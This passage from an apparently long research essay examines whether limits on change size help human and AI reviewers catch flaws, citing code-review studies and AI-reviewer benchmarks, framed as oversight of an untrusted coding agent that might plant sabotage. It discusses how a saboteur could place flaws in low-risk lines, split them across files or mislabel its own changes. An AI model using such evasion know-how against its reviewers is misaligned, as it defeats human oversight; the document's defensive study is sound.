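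Reviewers of the tangled change did raise more false alarms, six compared with one from the other group (p = 0.03). Tangling may therefore do its harm by making correct code look wrong. But this result is only suggestive, because it rests on seven comments and di Biase and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests.

The similar detection rates are weak evidence too. With 14 reviewers in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A reviewer can probably keep two purposes in mind over 100 lines, but may not manage ten over 5,000. The result is evidence against the idea that even a little tangling lowers detection, but a lot of tangling still might.

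If tangling is the problem, a size limit is a poor way to deal with it. An agent can fit three purposes into 100 lines and stay within the limit. The limit would also force the agent to split a long change with a single purpose, and the reviewer would see only part of that purpose in each piece. A rule of one purpose per change would address tangling more directly, although somebody would have to check that the agent had followed it.

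### What the models leave out

The reviewer's pace is fixed in the search formula, but people get tired. The U.S. Coast Guard lists fatigue among the factors that reduce how much an observer effectively covers. If c halves after the first hour of a 300-minute review of 1,000 lines, the chance of detection is 62% instead of 80%. Splitting the change across ten separate half-hour sessions would keep it at 80% without adding any review time, although a reviewer who took breaks from a single large diff would get the same benefit. False alarms can also slow the reviewer. Morse points out that someone searching for a book who keeps stopping to check the wrong ones covers fewer books per minute.

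The formula also assumes that every line is equally risky. If 100 of the 1,000 lines carry 90% of the risk and the reviewer spends all 30 minutes on those, the chance of detection is 0.9 × 80%, or 72%, compared with 15% for spreading the time evenly. This gain is much larger than any from splitting in the same 30 minutes. But it depends on the reviewer being right about where the risk is, and a saboteur can choose where to put the flaw. If the flaw is in the other 900 lines, this reviewer will not find it.

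Some flaws are visible only to a reviewer who compares code in two files. If each passage looks harmless alone, the reviewer must notice both and connect them. In the example of 30 minutes for 1,000 lines, the chance of noticing each passage is 15%, so the chance of noticing both is only about 2% if the two are independent, before allowing for any difficulty in connecting them. As a change grows, detection of such flaws would therefore fall faster than the formula suggests. Splitting the change would not help if the two passages ended up in different pull requests. The block-by-block model of false alarms has the same gap, because it scores each block separately and leaves out suspicions raised by a combination of blocks.

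Finally, reviewers may spend more time on larger changes. If their time grows in proportion to the number of lines, the formula predicts no fall in detection. If it grows only with the square root, a reviewer who spends 30 minutes on a 100-line diff spends about 95 minutes on a 1,000-line diff, and the chance of detecting a flaw in the larger diff is 40%, compared with 15% if the reviewer spends only 30 minutes on it. If a study records the size of each change and whether the reviewer found the flaw, but not how long the review took, its results can't show whether reviewers missed flaws because they struggle with large diffs or because they didn't have time to read them.

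## How human reviewers perform as changes grow

Human reviewers probably find a smaller share of the flaws in large changes than in small ones. But there is less evidence for this than the usual advice about change size suggests, and nearly all of it concerns honest mistakes.

### Comments and later bug fixes

In the newest large study, *Does Order Matter?* (September 2026), Rahman, Codabux and Roy examined 330,343 merged pull requests that each changed at least two files, drawn from 182 open-source projects. They had no list of the flaws that reviewers had missed, so they assumed that a review had missed a bug in a file if the next pull request to change that file did so in a bug-fixing commit. They identified bug-fixing commits by words such as "fix", "error" and "crash" in the commit messages. Two experienced developers checked a sample of 384 commits and agreed with the labels more than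 96% of the time.

By this measure, about 57% of the 756,814 file changes in the data still had a bug after review. That is much too high to be the rate at which reviewers miss bugs. The total includes only files that somebody changed again, and in a busy project many of those later changes will be fixes. A fix may also repair something that broke long before the review. The measure is more useful for comparing groups of files than for estimating how often reviewers miss bugs.

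The clearest result is that the odds of a given file drawing any review comment fell by about 8.7% with each additional file in the pull request. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 30% chance means odds of 0.43.) The reductions compound, so if a file in a two-file pull request has a 30% chance of drawing a comment, a file in a twelve-file pull request has a chance of about 15%. Reviewers would still comment on more files in the larger pull request, about 1.8 on average compared with 0.6, but on a smaller share of them.

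Limited attention would produce this pattern, but so would routine edits. A change to twelve files may include several where only a name or version number differs, leaving the reviewer nothing to say. A reviewer can also read a file closely, find no fault and leave no comment. Files that later needed a bug fix had 17% higher odds of having drawn a comment, after allowing for the size of the pull request. Reviewers seem to have had some sense of which files were risky without always finding the bug.

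GitHub and similar tools list the files of a pull request alphabetically. Of the files listed first, 56.7% later needed a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. With this much data, the relationship is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is very weak. The correlation between position and later bug fixes is 0.022, so position accounts for about 0.05% of the variation.

The risk also didn't rise steadily with size. More than 60% of files in pull requests of two or three files later needed a fix, compared with 35.1% at ten files and over 59% at twenty or more. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context and very large ones overwhelm them. That is plausible, but the measure can't separate how risky the code was from how well people reviewed it. Many small pull requests may be quick fixes to troublesome code that would soon need another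 fix no matter who reviewed it. The low figure at ten files could also come from a few projects with unusual habits, and Rahman and colleagues warn against treating ten as an ideal. Taken at face value, the figures give no reason to split twenty-file changes into two-file ones.

Rahman and colleagues claim only an association, for good reasons. Alphabetical order depends on file names, which reflect what files do, so early and late files may differ in how error-prone they are. The analysis doesn't control for a file's complexity or how often people change it, both of which help predict bugs. Only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file, so comparing positions partly means comparing large pull requests with pull requests of every size. Many reviewers also don't read files in the displayed order. In the team's earlier survey of 1,355 developers, 42.4% of reviewers said they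 followed it.

### The same bug in the first file and the last

An experiment can avoid most of these problems by moving a bug without changing it. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 participants, most of them software developers, to review a change to five Java files. The researchers put one bug in the first file and another in the last, without telling the participants, and swapped those two files for about half of them.

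One bug was similar to the free-delivery mistake at the online shop. The documentation promised a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2. The other was a missing `break` statement, which made the program add the default shipping surcharge to British orders as well as the British one.

| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
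|---|---|---|
| Discount condition | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Reviewers' odds of finding the discount bug were 64% lower when its file came last. They also found the missing `break` less often when its file came last, but that difference is small enough to be chance. Rahman and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that reviewers were 64% more likely to detect bugs in the first file, which confuses odds with probability and applies the discount bug's result to both bugs.

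Combining the results for the two bugs somewhat strengthens the case for a position effect. Of the 50 participants who found exactly one bug, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last. If position made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

Fregnan and colleagues also recorded which files were on the screen. The first file was visible for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, which suggests that participants found less in the last file partly because they spent less time on it. About three-quarters of participants said the position of the bugs had not influenced whether they found them.

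This is only indirect evidence about size, because everyone reviewed the same five files of 44 to 63 lines each. If attention fades as reviewers move down the list, the average file in a longer diff should get less attention. But the experiment can't show whether attention keeps falling after the fifth file or levels off. Fregnan and colleagues chose five files partly because they expected more participants to give up on longer reviews.

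### Small and large changes compared

*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) reports an earlier experiment that did vary the size of the change. Its 50 participants, 46 of them professional developers, reviewed three changes to a text editor. They saw 31 lines for the smallest change, and 233 and 490 for the other two.

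Some flaws are easier to see than others, so Baum and colleagues compared the same kind of flaw across change sizes. They put one call with two swapped arguments into the small change and two such calls into one of the large changes. In the small change, a method for moving a table column took the old position and then the new one, but the call passed the new position first. To find the flaw, a reviewer had to compare the call with the method's definition in another part of the diff.

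Reviewers were significantly more effective on the small change. Baum and colleagues also tested the working memory of 45 participants by having them remember letters while doing arithmetic. Participants with more working memory were moderately better at finding flaws that required them to consider several parts of the code together, but it made almost no difference for other flaws.

The memory result suggests another reason why flaws spread over several places may be harder to find in a longer diff. The passages a reviewer needs to compare may be further apart, with more code to keep in mind between them. However, Baum and colleagues did not separately test whether this distance lowered detection.

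The two large changes also had roughly five and seven times as many branches and conditions as the small one, by a standard measure of complexity, and at least three times as many flaws. Everyone reviewed the small change first, when they were freshest but least familiar with the program. The result shows that reviewers do worse on changes that are both larger and more complex, but not how much harder the small change would have been to review with 400 simple lines added.

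### Security defects that reviewers missed

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compares 516 code reviews that caught a real security defect with 374 that approved code containing one. The reviews come from Chromium OS, the open-source operating system on which Google's ChromeOS is based. The study uses a case-control design, common in medicine, in which researchers take two groups with different outcomes and look back for what distinguished them.

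To find the first group, Paul and colleagues searched 404,878 reviews for comments containing any of 105 security-related words. They read 1,337 of the comments and kept the reviews in which a reviewer pointed out a vulnerability and the code's author accepted the criticism. For the second group, they took 239 security defects from the project's bug tracker and traced the faulty lines back to the changes that introduced them.

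They then built a statistical model of which factors separated the two groups. An odds ratio above 1 means reviewers were more likely to catch the defect as the factor increased, and a ratio below 1 means they were less likely to.

| Factor | Odds ratio for catching the defect |
|---|---|
| Number of directories in the change | 0.76 |
| Change marked as a bug fix | 4.55 |
| Review time | 1.01 |
| Reviewer's share of earlier reviews of the file | 1.83 |
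| Reviewer's total number of earlier reviews | 0.99 |
| Number of reviewers | 1.04 (not significant) |

The number of directories (folders of files) a change touches measures how widely it is spread across the program. This was the strongest predictor in the model. If reviewers had a 50% chance of catching a defect, an odds ratio of 0.76 for one more directory would reduce that chance to about 43%. The same calculation may not hold across many directories, because the model allowed the effect to vary with the number of directories.

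The numbers of directories, files and changed lines were so closely correlated that Paul and colleagues kept only directories in the model, so the result does not separate the effect of a change's length from the effect of its spread. Reviewers may have struggled because the changes were long, because they touched many files, or because the files belonged to different parts of the system. A limit on changed lines would address length more directly than spread across the system.

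The label "bug fix" had an odds ratio of 4.55, which would raise a 50% chance of detection to 82%. Paul and colleagues think reviewers are more cautious when they know a change is meant to repair a bug. If so, the same person can review much better or worse depending on what they expect to find. A project that wants extra caution with an untrusted agent's work therefore can't let the agent label its own changes.

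The odds ratio of 1.01 for review time is weak evidence about whether reviewers would catch more defects if they read for longer. Paul and colleagues measured the time from the start of the review until somebody merged or abandoned the change, which can include days when nobody was reading it. Catching a defect may also lengthen this time, since the author then has to correct the code and submit it again.

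The number of reviewers made no significant difference to whether a defect was caught, and people who had done more reviews overall were slightly less likely to catch one. Paul and colleagues suggest fatigue or hurried reviews as possible reasons. Reviewers who had often reviewed the same file were more likely to catch a defect. This suggests that assigning someone who knows the code may help more than adding another reviewer, though the study did not test either policy.

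The caught defects include all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous and 109 of 122 failures to coordinate parts of a program that run at the same time. The missed defects include 72 of 81 failures to check input and 58 of 66 failures to control access. Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers do well when a few lines are enough to reveal the problem and badly when they need to run the code or understand more of the program. These shares are not detection rates, because the researchers found the caught and missed defects in different ways. Their search words included "race", "overflow" and the names of several dangerous functions, which would have favoured defects that reviewers describe in those terms.

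The model does not include defect type. If defects that require wide knowledge of the program tend to occur in changes spread across many directories, some of the apparent effect of directories may be an effect of defect type. The tracing method could also have exaggerated the role of size. When the faulty lines led back to several changes, Paul and colleagues gave priority to those that contributed the most lines. They checked the results by hand, but large changes may still have been more likely to end up in the "missed" group.

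Even so, this is the most relevant of the observational studies, because it concerns real security defects in a project where review is mandatory. It gives projects some reason to allow more review time for changes spread over many directories, but it does not suggest any particular line limit.

### Where the advice of 200 to 400 lines comes from

Developers often hear that they should review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time. Atlassian, which sells software development tools, gives this advice and credits it to a Cisco study. Cisco's developers did the reviews, but SmartBear, which sells code review software, did the analysis. SmartBear's founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's that 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews on 3.2 million lines of code over 10 months. According to SmartBear's article on CM Crossroads, they used the company's own product, which recorded the lines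 reviewed, hours spent and defects found.

The main finding, also published in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, is that defect density, the number of defects reviewers found per 1,000 lines, fell sharply once a review exceeded 200 lines. A page on SmartBear's website adds that it is almost zero after 400 lines. Defect density depends equally on how well reviewers did their job and how many defects there were to find, though it is often read as a measure of review quality.

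Nobody knew how many defects the Cisco code contained, so the fall in defects reported per 1,000 lines as changes grew could have come from worse reviewing, cleaner code or both. Suppose small changes contain 20 defects per 1,000 lines and large ones contain 5, perhaps because large changes include more code that was only moved. Reviewers who find 60% of the defects in both will report 12 per 1,000 lines in the small changes and 3 in the large ones.

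Cohen's figures also seem inconsistent with the advice, since 3.2 million lines over 2,500 reviews is an average of 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the recommended maximum. A few enormous reviews may have raised the average, or the 3.2 million may be the size of the whole program rather than the code under review.

The recommended size may reflect a limit on how long reviewers stay effective. A review of SmartBear's book about the study, also in Dr. Dobb's, reports that the Cisco developers did best at about 300 lines an hour or less and that their effectiveness dropped steeply after about an hour. Those two figures imply about 300 lines per sitting. If so, a reviewer who took breaks could work through a longer change at the same pace.

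SmartBear had a commercial interest in showing that quick reviews with its software work well. Conley was wary of the study for this reason, and thought it seemed a bit like a sales pitch (*Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*). That interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, and it is not obvious that the company would gain more from recommending 200 lines than 600. The study's design is a bigger weakness, because nobody randomly assigned changes of different sizes to reviewers or knew how many defects the reviewers had missed. SmartBear acknowledges that its article gives conclusions without explaining the statistical methods or controls, and refers readers to a chapter of its book.

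A few hundred lines may still be a sensible amount to read at once. Baum and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that smaller changes are easier to review, but it compared only three changes, too few to locate a threshold. For a project that reviews an untrusted agent's code, 400 lines is a rule of thumb about reviewers' concentration, not a measured point at which sabotage becomes hard to find.

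### What accidental flaws reveal about sabotage

The flaws in these studies were nearly all accidents or imitations of accidents. *Which bugs are missed in code reviews* (Khoshnoud, Rezaei Nasab and colleagues, 2022) identified 187 bugs in open-source projects that reviewers missed and developers reported after merging the code. In about half, the program did not do what its requirements specified or its programmers intended. Only four were security bugs. The later bug fixes that Rahman and colleagues counted probably corrected a similar range of everyday faults.

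The defects in Chromium OS are closer to what a saboteur might want, but none of Paul and colleagues' 15 categories is for malicious code. In the experiments, the researchers planted flaws, but they chose common or realistic mistakes and did not try to make them look innocent to someone checking for sabotage.

The effect of size is more likely than the detection rates to carry over to sabotage, at least in direction, because reviewers will miss any flaw on a line they don't read, whether or not it was deliberate. The drop in detection may be smaller in absolute terms, though. Suppose reviewers read the flawed line 90% of the time in a small change and 45% of the time in a large one. If they recognise 80% of the accidental flaws they read, detection falls from 72% to 36%. If they recognise only 20% of the deliberate ones, it falls from 18% to 9%. Detection halves in both cases, but limiting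 the size of changes would raise detection of deliberate flaws only from 9% to 18%.

Reviewers may also respond differently to a change that has been deliberately enlarged. Honest large changes tend to involve complicated work, which may be what makes them hard to review. Unnecessary lines from an untrusted agent could be easier to dismiss, or they could take just as much of the reviewer's time. The observational studies can't show which, because they don't identify any deliberately enlarged changes.

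Reviewers might also read more carefully if they distrust the author. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tested a related idea by tracking the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. Some passages were labelled as AI-generated, although people had written all the code. Participants looked at the labelled passages for up to 60% longer, but the length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a sign of thoroughness, did not change.

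Khojah and colleagues put faults into the files but did not measure whether participants found them, so the extra time may or may not have helped. The label also didn't warn participants that the author might be hostile, and such a warning could have a stronger effect. Because the files were short, the experiment can't show whether people would keep up the extra attention over a diff of several thousand lines.

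None of these studies ran the most direct test, which would randomly assign reviewers to a short or a long diff containing the same flaw, designed to escape notice. Fregnan and colleagues moved the same bug but kept the amount of code constant. Baum and colleagues varied the amount of code, but the flaw and its surroundings changed too. In the splitting experiment by di Biase and colleagues, both groups reviewed the same code.

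Such a test would need many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 97 reviewers in each group. For a fall from 18% to 9%, as in the example of deliberate flaws, they would need about 225 in each. Fregnan and colleagues had 372 people open their five-file experiment and got 106 usable reviews. Researchers would probably lose an even larger share of the participants given the long diff, and those who finished might be unusually patient.

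## How AI reviewers perform as changes grow

Researchers can show one AI model the same flaw many times in different surroundings, while the same test with people would need hundreds of reviewers. Results so far mostly match those for people, with AI reviewers finding a smaller share of flaws as the amount of code grows. But the newest models find far more flaws than earlier ones did, and most of the flaws they miss are in files they opened.

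### What an AI reviewer takes in

The simplest AI reviewer receives a single prompt containing the diff, its description and an instruction to report problems, and answers from that text alone. A reviewer with tools can also search the codebase, open other files, read earlier commits and run code. The results become part of the model's input.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers that could use tools on their CRBugBench benchmark. Each reviewer got a pull request's title, description and diff, along with a working copy of the whole repository and its earlier history. The researchers didn't tell it that the change contained a bug. It explored freely, then listed its findings from most to least severe.

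All the text an AI reviewer reads has to fit into its context window, the most text it can process at once. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, has a window of roughly 500,000 characters. At 40 characters a line, a 1,000-line diff takes up 8% of that.

When a code change fits in the context window, the model receives every line, but it still has to find the few lines that matter and work out how they affect each other. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (Basic and Giaretta, 2026) reviews 102 studies of language models and code security, and distinguishes failures where the prompt left out necessary code from failures where the model had the code but did not use it well. A larger window helps only with the first kind of failure.

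### The same flaw in files of different sizes

The clearest demonstration of this comes from now-outdated models. In *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and two Mixtral models on 794 files with known vulnerabilities. The files contained three kinds of flaw that come from trusting outside input too much: cross-site scripting (a web page runs code an outsider supplied), SQL injection (outside input changes a database command) and path traversal (a request reaches files it should not). They told each model which kind of flaw to look for and asked it to copy out a faulty line if it found one.

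The models found fewer flaws in longer files, and fewer flaws that were far from the start of a file. These two effects are hard to separate in real files, since only a long file can have a flaw 20,000 characters in. The files also differed in many other ways.

Sovrano and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with five flaws of each kind. For each flaw, they built files of 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 25,000 characters, placing the flawed passage 500 characters further along in each successive file of the same length. They filled the rest of each file with other code from the flaw's original file or repository. This gave 530 files for each kind of flaw, and each model reviewed every file five times.

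The models detected fewer flaws as files grew, and detection fell more steeply the later a flaw appeared in the file. In the largest files, they mostly found flaws near the beginning and missed those near the end, which the researchers call being "lost in the end". Yet 25,000 characters fill only about 5% of GPT-4o's context window.

The models may have missed flaws near the end of the file because they could name only one faulty line, not because they ignored the end. A model that chose the first suspicious line would miss a later flaw even if it had processed that flaw properly. When the models were wrong about the longest files, they tended to pick a line in the first 6,000 characters, which fits either explanation. A reviewer that can list several problems has less reason to stop at the first.

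The researchers then cut the 794 real files into pieces and asked the models about each piece separately. With the best piece size for each model and kind of flaw, recall rose by an average of over 37% in relative terms, and average recall went from about 38% to 51%.

That gain probably overstates the benefit of smaller inputs. Sovrano and colleagues chose the best sizes using the same files on which they measured the improvement, and splitting a file gives the model several chances to find the flaw instead of one. False alarms also increased, mostly because a piece could contain the code that put outside input into a database command but not the earlier code that had made the input safe.

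The best piece size for finding flaws ranged from 500 characters, about a dozen lines, to 6,500. Cross-site scripting was usually easiest to find in the smallest pieces, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o found path traversal best in the largest. So no single size limit would have suited every kind of flaw, even for these models.

### Change size and newer models

One recent comparison seems to show that the size of a change greatly affects how well newer models review it. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, tested five models on 150 code changes. They scored the models by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of a reviewer's reports that are correct) and has a maximum of 1. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model overall, scored 0.657 on diffs under 10 lines, 0.800 on diffs of 10 to 50 lines, 0.070 on 50 to 150 lines and 0.043 on anything larger.

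This collapse is weak evidence about the effect of size, because almost all the small diffs were artificial and the large ones were real. The researchers made 100 of the changes by inserting simple bugs into code templates, and none of these was longer than 40 lines. The other 50 were real pull requests, and 48 of them had more than 50 lines.

The way Kumar and colleagues scored the real changes is also a problem. These changes were bug fixes, and the researchers treated the lines each fix removed or altered as the location of the bug, so a reviewer could apparently lose marks for not objecting to a fault that the change was repairing. One of the researchers also works for VibeOps, which sells AI code review, and the study used the company's review prompt.

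CRBugBench is a much better source. It has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source repositories, with a median of 189 changed lines. Human reviewers caught about half of the bugs before the change was merged, and people found the rest later. A review succeeds if a panel of three language models judges that the known bug is among its first five findings. Yang and colleagues checked a sample of these judgements by hand and agreed with nearly all of them.

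Including bugs that people found later is important for measuring the effect of size. Many other benchmarks, such as ContextCRBench and c-CRAB, which Yang and colleagues cite, use human review comments as the answer key. c-CRAB turns the comments into tests and checks whether a coding agent can use the AI review to write a repair that passes them. If human reviewers miss more in large changes, an answer key based on their comments will leave out many of the harder flaws, and AI reviewers will look better on large changes than they are.

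Yang and colleagues ran ten models on the tasks and estimated how each feature of a change or bug was related to the odds of detection, holding the other features constant. The last column of the table shows how each odds ratio would change a 50% chance of detection.

| Feature | Odds ratio | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| More changed lines (one standard deviation) | 0.591 | 37% |
| More kinds of file in the change, such as code, tests and settings | 0.795 | 44% |
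| Bug fix rather than a new feature | 0.521 | 34% |
| Bug visible in the diff itself | 2.621 | 72% |
| Severe bug | 1.906 | 66% |
| Larger repository | Not significant | 50% |

The analysis uses the logarithm of the number of lines, so each standard deviation multiplies the size of the change by a constant factor. A reviewer with a 72% chance of catching a bug in a change of average size would have a 60% chance at one standard deviation above average and 47% at two. The drop remains after allowing for how severe the bug was and whether it was visible in the diff.

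This is still only an association, since the bugs in large changes may be harder to find in ways that the analysis did not measure. Most of the reviewers also reported only two to four findings per change. A large change probably contains more that is worth reporting, so reviewers are more likely to leave out the one known bug.

A single new feature can involve code, tests and settings, so a change that mixes them is not necessarily tangled. The lower odds for mixed changes therefore do not show that AI reviewers have more trouble finding bugs when a change has unrelated purposes.

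AI reviewers were less likely to catch a defect in a bug fix, whereas Paul and colleagues found that people were more likely to catch a security defect in a change marked as a bug fix. Yang and colleagues suggest that an AI reviewer concentrates on whether the fix works and pays less attention to what else it might break. The two studies measured different defects in different ways, but their results suggest that advice based on human reviewers may not apply to AI ones.

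These bugs were all accidental. For planted flaws, *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison close to the direct test that nobody has run on people. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5 caught 90% of 143 flaws when shown the relevant commits and 80% of the same flaws when shown the full history (p = 0.006). In practice, a reviewer does not know in advance which commits are relevant, so a project could not simply choose the easier task.

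### False alarms in longer code

CRBugBench has no false-alarm rate, because each task has one known bug and the researchers did not check whether the other findings were right. Claude Opus 5 reported about six findings per change, so on average at least five probably concerned something other than the known bug. Some of these may have been real problems that nobody had recorded.

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured false alarms using 500 pull requests that needed correction and 500 that did not. The two groups had similar numbers of files and lines, so a reviewer could not do well just by treating large changes as suspicious. The best combination of review tool and model, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 23% of the known problems and raised 1.1 false alarms per pull request. It found 41% of the known problems that affected how the program behaved. One of the worst combinations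 raised 7.6 false alarms per pull request.

These counts may be too high, since any valid criticism that the human reviewers had not made would count as a false alarm. They also come from models of early to mid-2025. Zeng and colleagues left out pull requests with more than 10 commits, so their results provide little evidence about the largest changes.

Not all models raise false alarms in proportion to the length of a change. A reviewer that did, and that raised 1.1 false alarms on an average change of 182 lines, would raise about 30 on a 5,000-line change. Basic and Giaretta report that Jiao and colleagues found more false alarms on longer code with Llama models and fewer with DeepSeek models. They also cite work by Zhou and colleagues in which accuracy fell and false alarms rose for inputs of more than 3,000 characters. Their literature review excludes AI reviewers that work as agents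 with tools, so it doesn't show how current ones behave.

The results from Kumar and colleagues suggest a reason for the disagreement. The median real diff in their study was more than 20 times as long as the median artificial one, but Haiku 4.5 reported only about twice as many findings per diff on the real ones (2.0 against 0.9). GLM-5 Turbo reported fewer on real diffs than on artificial ones (0.1 against 0.7). The models seem to limit how much they report, and some report almost nothing on long, messy changes. That keeps false alarms down, but a reviewer that reports about the same number of problems regardless of length will probably leave out more real ones as diffs grow.

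Yang and colleagues compared their standard review prompt, which asked only for important findings, with one that asked for a comprehensive list. With the comprehensive prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate rose from about 57% to 63% at slightly lower cost, but it reported roughly 50% more findings for someone to check. Some of the earlier misses were therefore probably bugs that the model could find but had not reported, although the new prompt may also have made it search more thoroughly.

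### The case that size matters less for AI reviewers

The fall in detection on CRBugBench may come from how people currently use AI reviewers rather than from a limit on what they can do. In the search formula, detection depends on the time spent per line. A person can review carefully for only a few hours a day, but a project can buy as much AI review as it can afford. It can have a model review a large diff in small parts and then as a whole, then have a fresh copy with no memory of the first review start again. A fresh copy doesn't get tired, so it reviews the tenth part as carefully as the first.

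The cost of AI review is low enough to make reviewing a large change in small parts realistic. On CRBugBench, a review by Claude Opus 5 cost an average of $2.97 and took about 10 minutes. Reviewing 535,496 lines, the size of Bun before its rewrite, in parts of 189 lines would take about 2,800 reviews and cost roughly $8,400 at the same cost per part. A person would need about half a year to read it all, while the AI reviews could run in parallel and finish in a day.

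An AI reviewer with tools can also run the code, so it can check some things it would otherwise have to judge by reading. In one CRBugBench task, Opus 5 installed the development tools and built the program, which proved that a required file was missing from the result. Running code can also reduce false alarms. Basic and Giaretta describe a system by Chen and colleagues that tested suspected vulnerabilities by running the program and had a false-alarm rate of 4.3%. They cite a rate of 63% for GPT-4, though that figure comes from a different study with different tests.

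The size of the surrounding program also seems to matter little. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in detection between small and large repositories after allowing for the size of the diff. Reviewers with tools can apparently navigate a large program without reading all of it. AI reviewers are also improving quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, caught 47.7% of the bugs, and Opus 5, from July, caught 71.9%. AI reviewers were also relatively better than human reviewers at catching severe bugs, which matter most for sabotage.

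This is a strong case, and the measured size effect does not refute it, because the reviewers in CRBugBench decided for themselves when to stop. Half of the GPT-5.6 Sol reviews had ended by turn 17 and half of the Opus 5 reviews by turn 35, where a turn is one step of the model's work, such as opening a file. If reviewers did not increase their effort in proportion to the size of the diff, detection would fall for that reason, and a larger budget might restore it. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers a fixed amount of computing per changed line and checking whether size still affected detection.

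Yang and colleagues also ran four of the best models on 800 tasks from two private repositories at a large company, and performance dropped by up to 25.5%. These repositories averaged more than 100,000 source files each, compared with about 3,000 for the open-source projects. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private tasks were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks, but this difference explained only a fifth of the gap. The models may also have seen some of the open-source code, or even the later fixes, in training, which could not have happened with the private code. Repository size may therefore not be the cause of the drop, but the reassuring result about size still may not extend to very large company systems.

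The low price of reviewing half a million lines doesn't include checking the findings. At about six findings per part, 2,800 reviews would produce nearly 18,000 findings. Deciding which ones were real would take a person about 1,500 hours at five minutes each, longer than reading the code. Automatic checks could settle many of them, but only where running the program can show whether a finding is right. The project would still need a review of the whole to catch flaws that span several parts.

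### Unread lines and misjudged lines

More compute should help most with code that the reviewer never examined. Yang and colleagues traced the steps taken by six leading models and found that unexamined code was a small part of the problem. The reviewers opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and reported some problem in that file in 80.2%, but identified the actual bug in only 56.2%.

| What happened in the runs that missed the bug | Share of all runs | Share of misses |
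|---|---|---|
| Reviewer never opened the file | 4.4% | 10% |
| Reviewer opened the file but reported nothing in it | 15.4% | 35% |
| Reviewer reported something in the file but not the bug | 24.0% | 55% |

Opus 5 identified the bug in 75% of runs and reported something in the right file in 91.9%. In about two-thirds of the runs where it missed the bug, it still reported something else in the right file.

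The reviewers may have opened the file containing the bug but skimmed past the bug itself, so these figures don't prove that they examined it and misjudged it. If they did skim, more effort could help, and it does up to a point. When Yang and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from low to maximum, detection rose from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. Zeng and colleagues had a model combine several reviews of the same change, which raised F1 by up to 44% in relative terms.

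Repeated review shows the limits of extra computing more clearly. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review each change five times and then merge the findings into one list. A single review caught about 57% of the bugs, while the merged reviews caught 62% at about 5.5 times the cost of a single review. If each review had an independent 57% chance of catching any given bug, five reviews together would be expected to catch more than 98%.

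The merging step may have discarded some correct findings, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. More likely, the reviews kept missing the same bugs. Using a different model for each of the three reviews did not help either. Detection was about 60%, compared with 61% when all three reviews came from the same model.

Some bugs are therefore hard for these models to find even after repeated attempts. Yang and colleagues' examples include bugs that a reviewer can recognise only by knowing how an outside library behaves or what the rest of the program requires. In other cases, the reviewers accepted the author's statement of what the code did without checking it. In one of these, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as the correct version to compare the rest of the file against.

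Extra computing can correct some of these errors if it is used for a different kind of check, such as running the code. A reviewer that has misunderstood a line may reach the same conclusion on a second reading, but a test that runs the line can prove the reviewer wrong. The reviewers in CRBugBench used only 8% of their turns to run code, so they could do more of this. But a test helps only if it covers the situation in which the fault appears, and a reviewer that is convinced a line is correct has little reason to test it.

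A smaller diff would not help with such errors either, unless the surrounding code had caused the misunderstanding. An untrusted agent's description of its own change is a particular concern, because a reviewer can accept it unchecked as easily for a 20-line diff as for a 2,000-line one. A project can reduce that risk by having the reviewer work out what the code does before seeing the description, and then compare the two.

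## Size limits and the splitting of large changes

There is little direct evidence that size limits help reviewers find flaws. In the closest experiment, splitting a change reduced false alarms but not the number of missed flaws. Most published guidance recommends one purpose per change and gives at most a rough line count. A limit may still be worth having, depending on how much time reviewers spend on the pieces and whether anyone checks what the pieces do together.

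### How a size limit works

Suppose the online shop limits changes to 400 lines, and a coding agent submits a pull request that lets customers track their deliveries. The diff has four parts:

| Part of the diff | Lines added | Lines removed | Counts towards the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and tests for the tracking page, in 9 files | 260 | 90 | Yes |
| Code that a tool generated | 1,800 | 0 | No |
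| Lock file | 2,300 | 1,800 | No |
| File moved to another folder | 700 | 700 | No |

A lock file, which a tool normally writes, lists the exact version of every outside package that the program uses. The pull request has 7,650 lines in total, far over a limit of either 400 or 800. If the project exempts the last three parts, only 350 lines count and the pull request passes under either limit, so the exemptions matter more here than which of the two limits applies.

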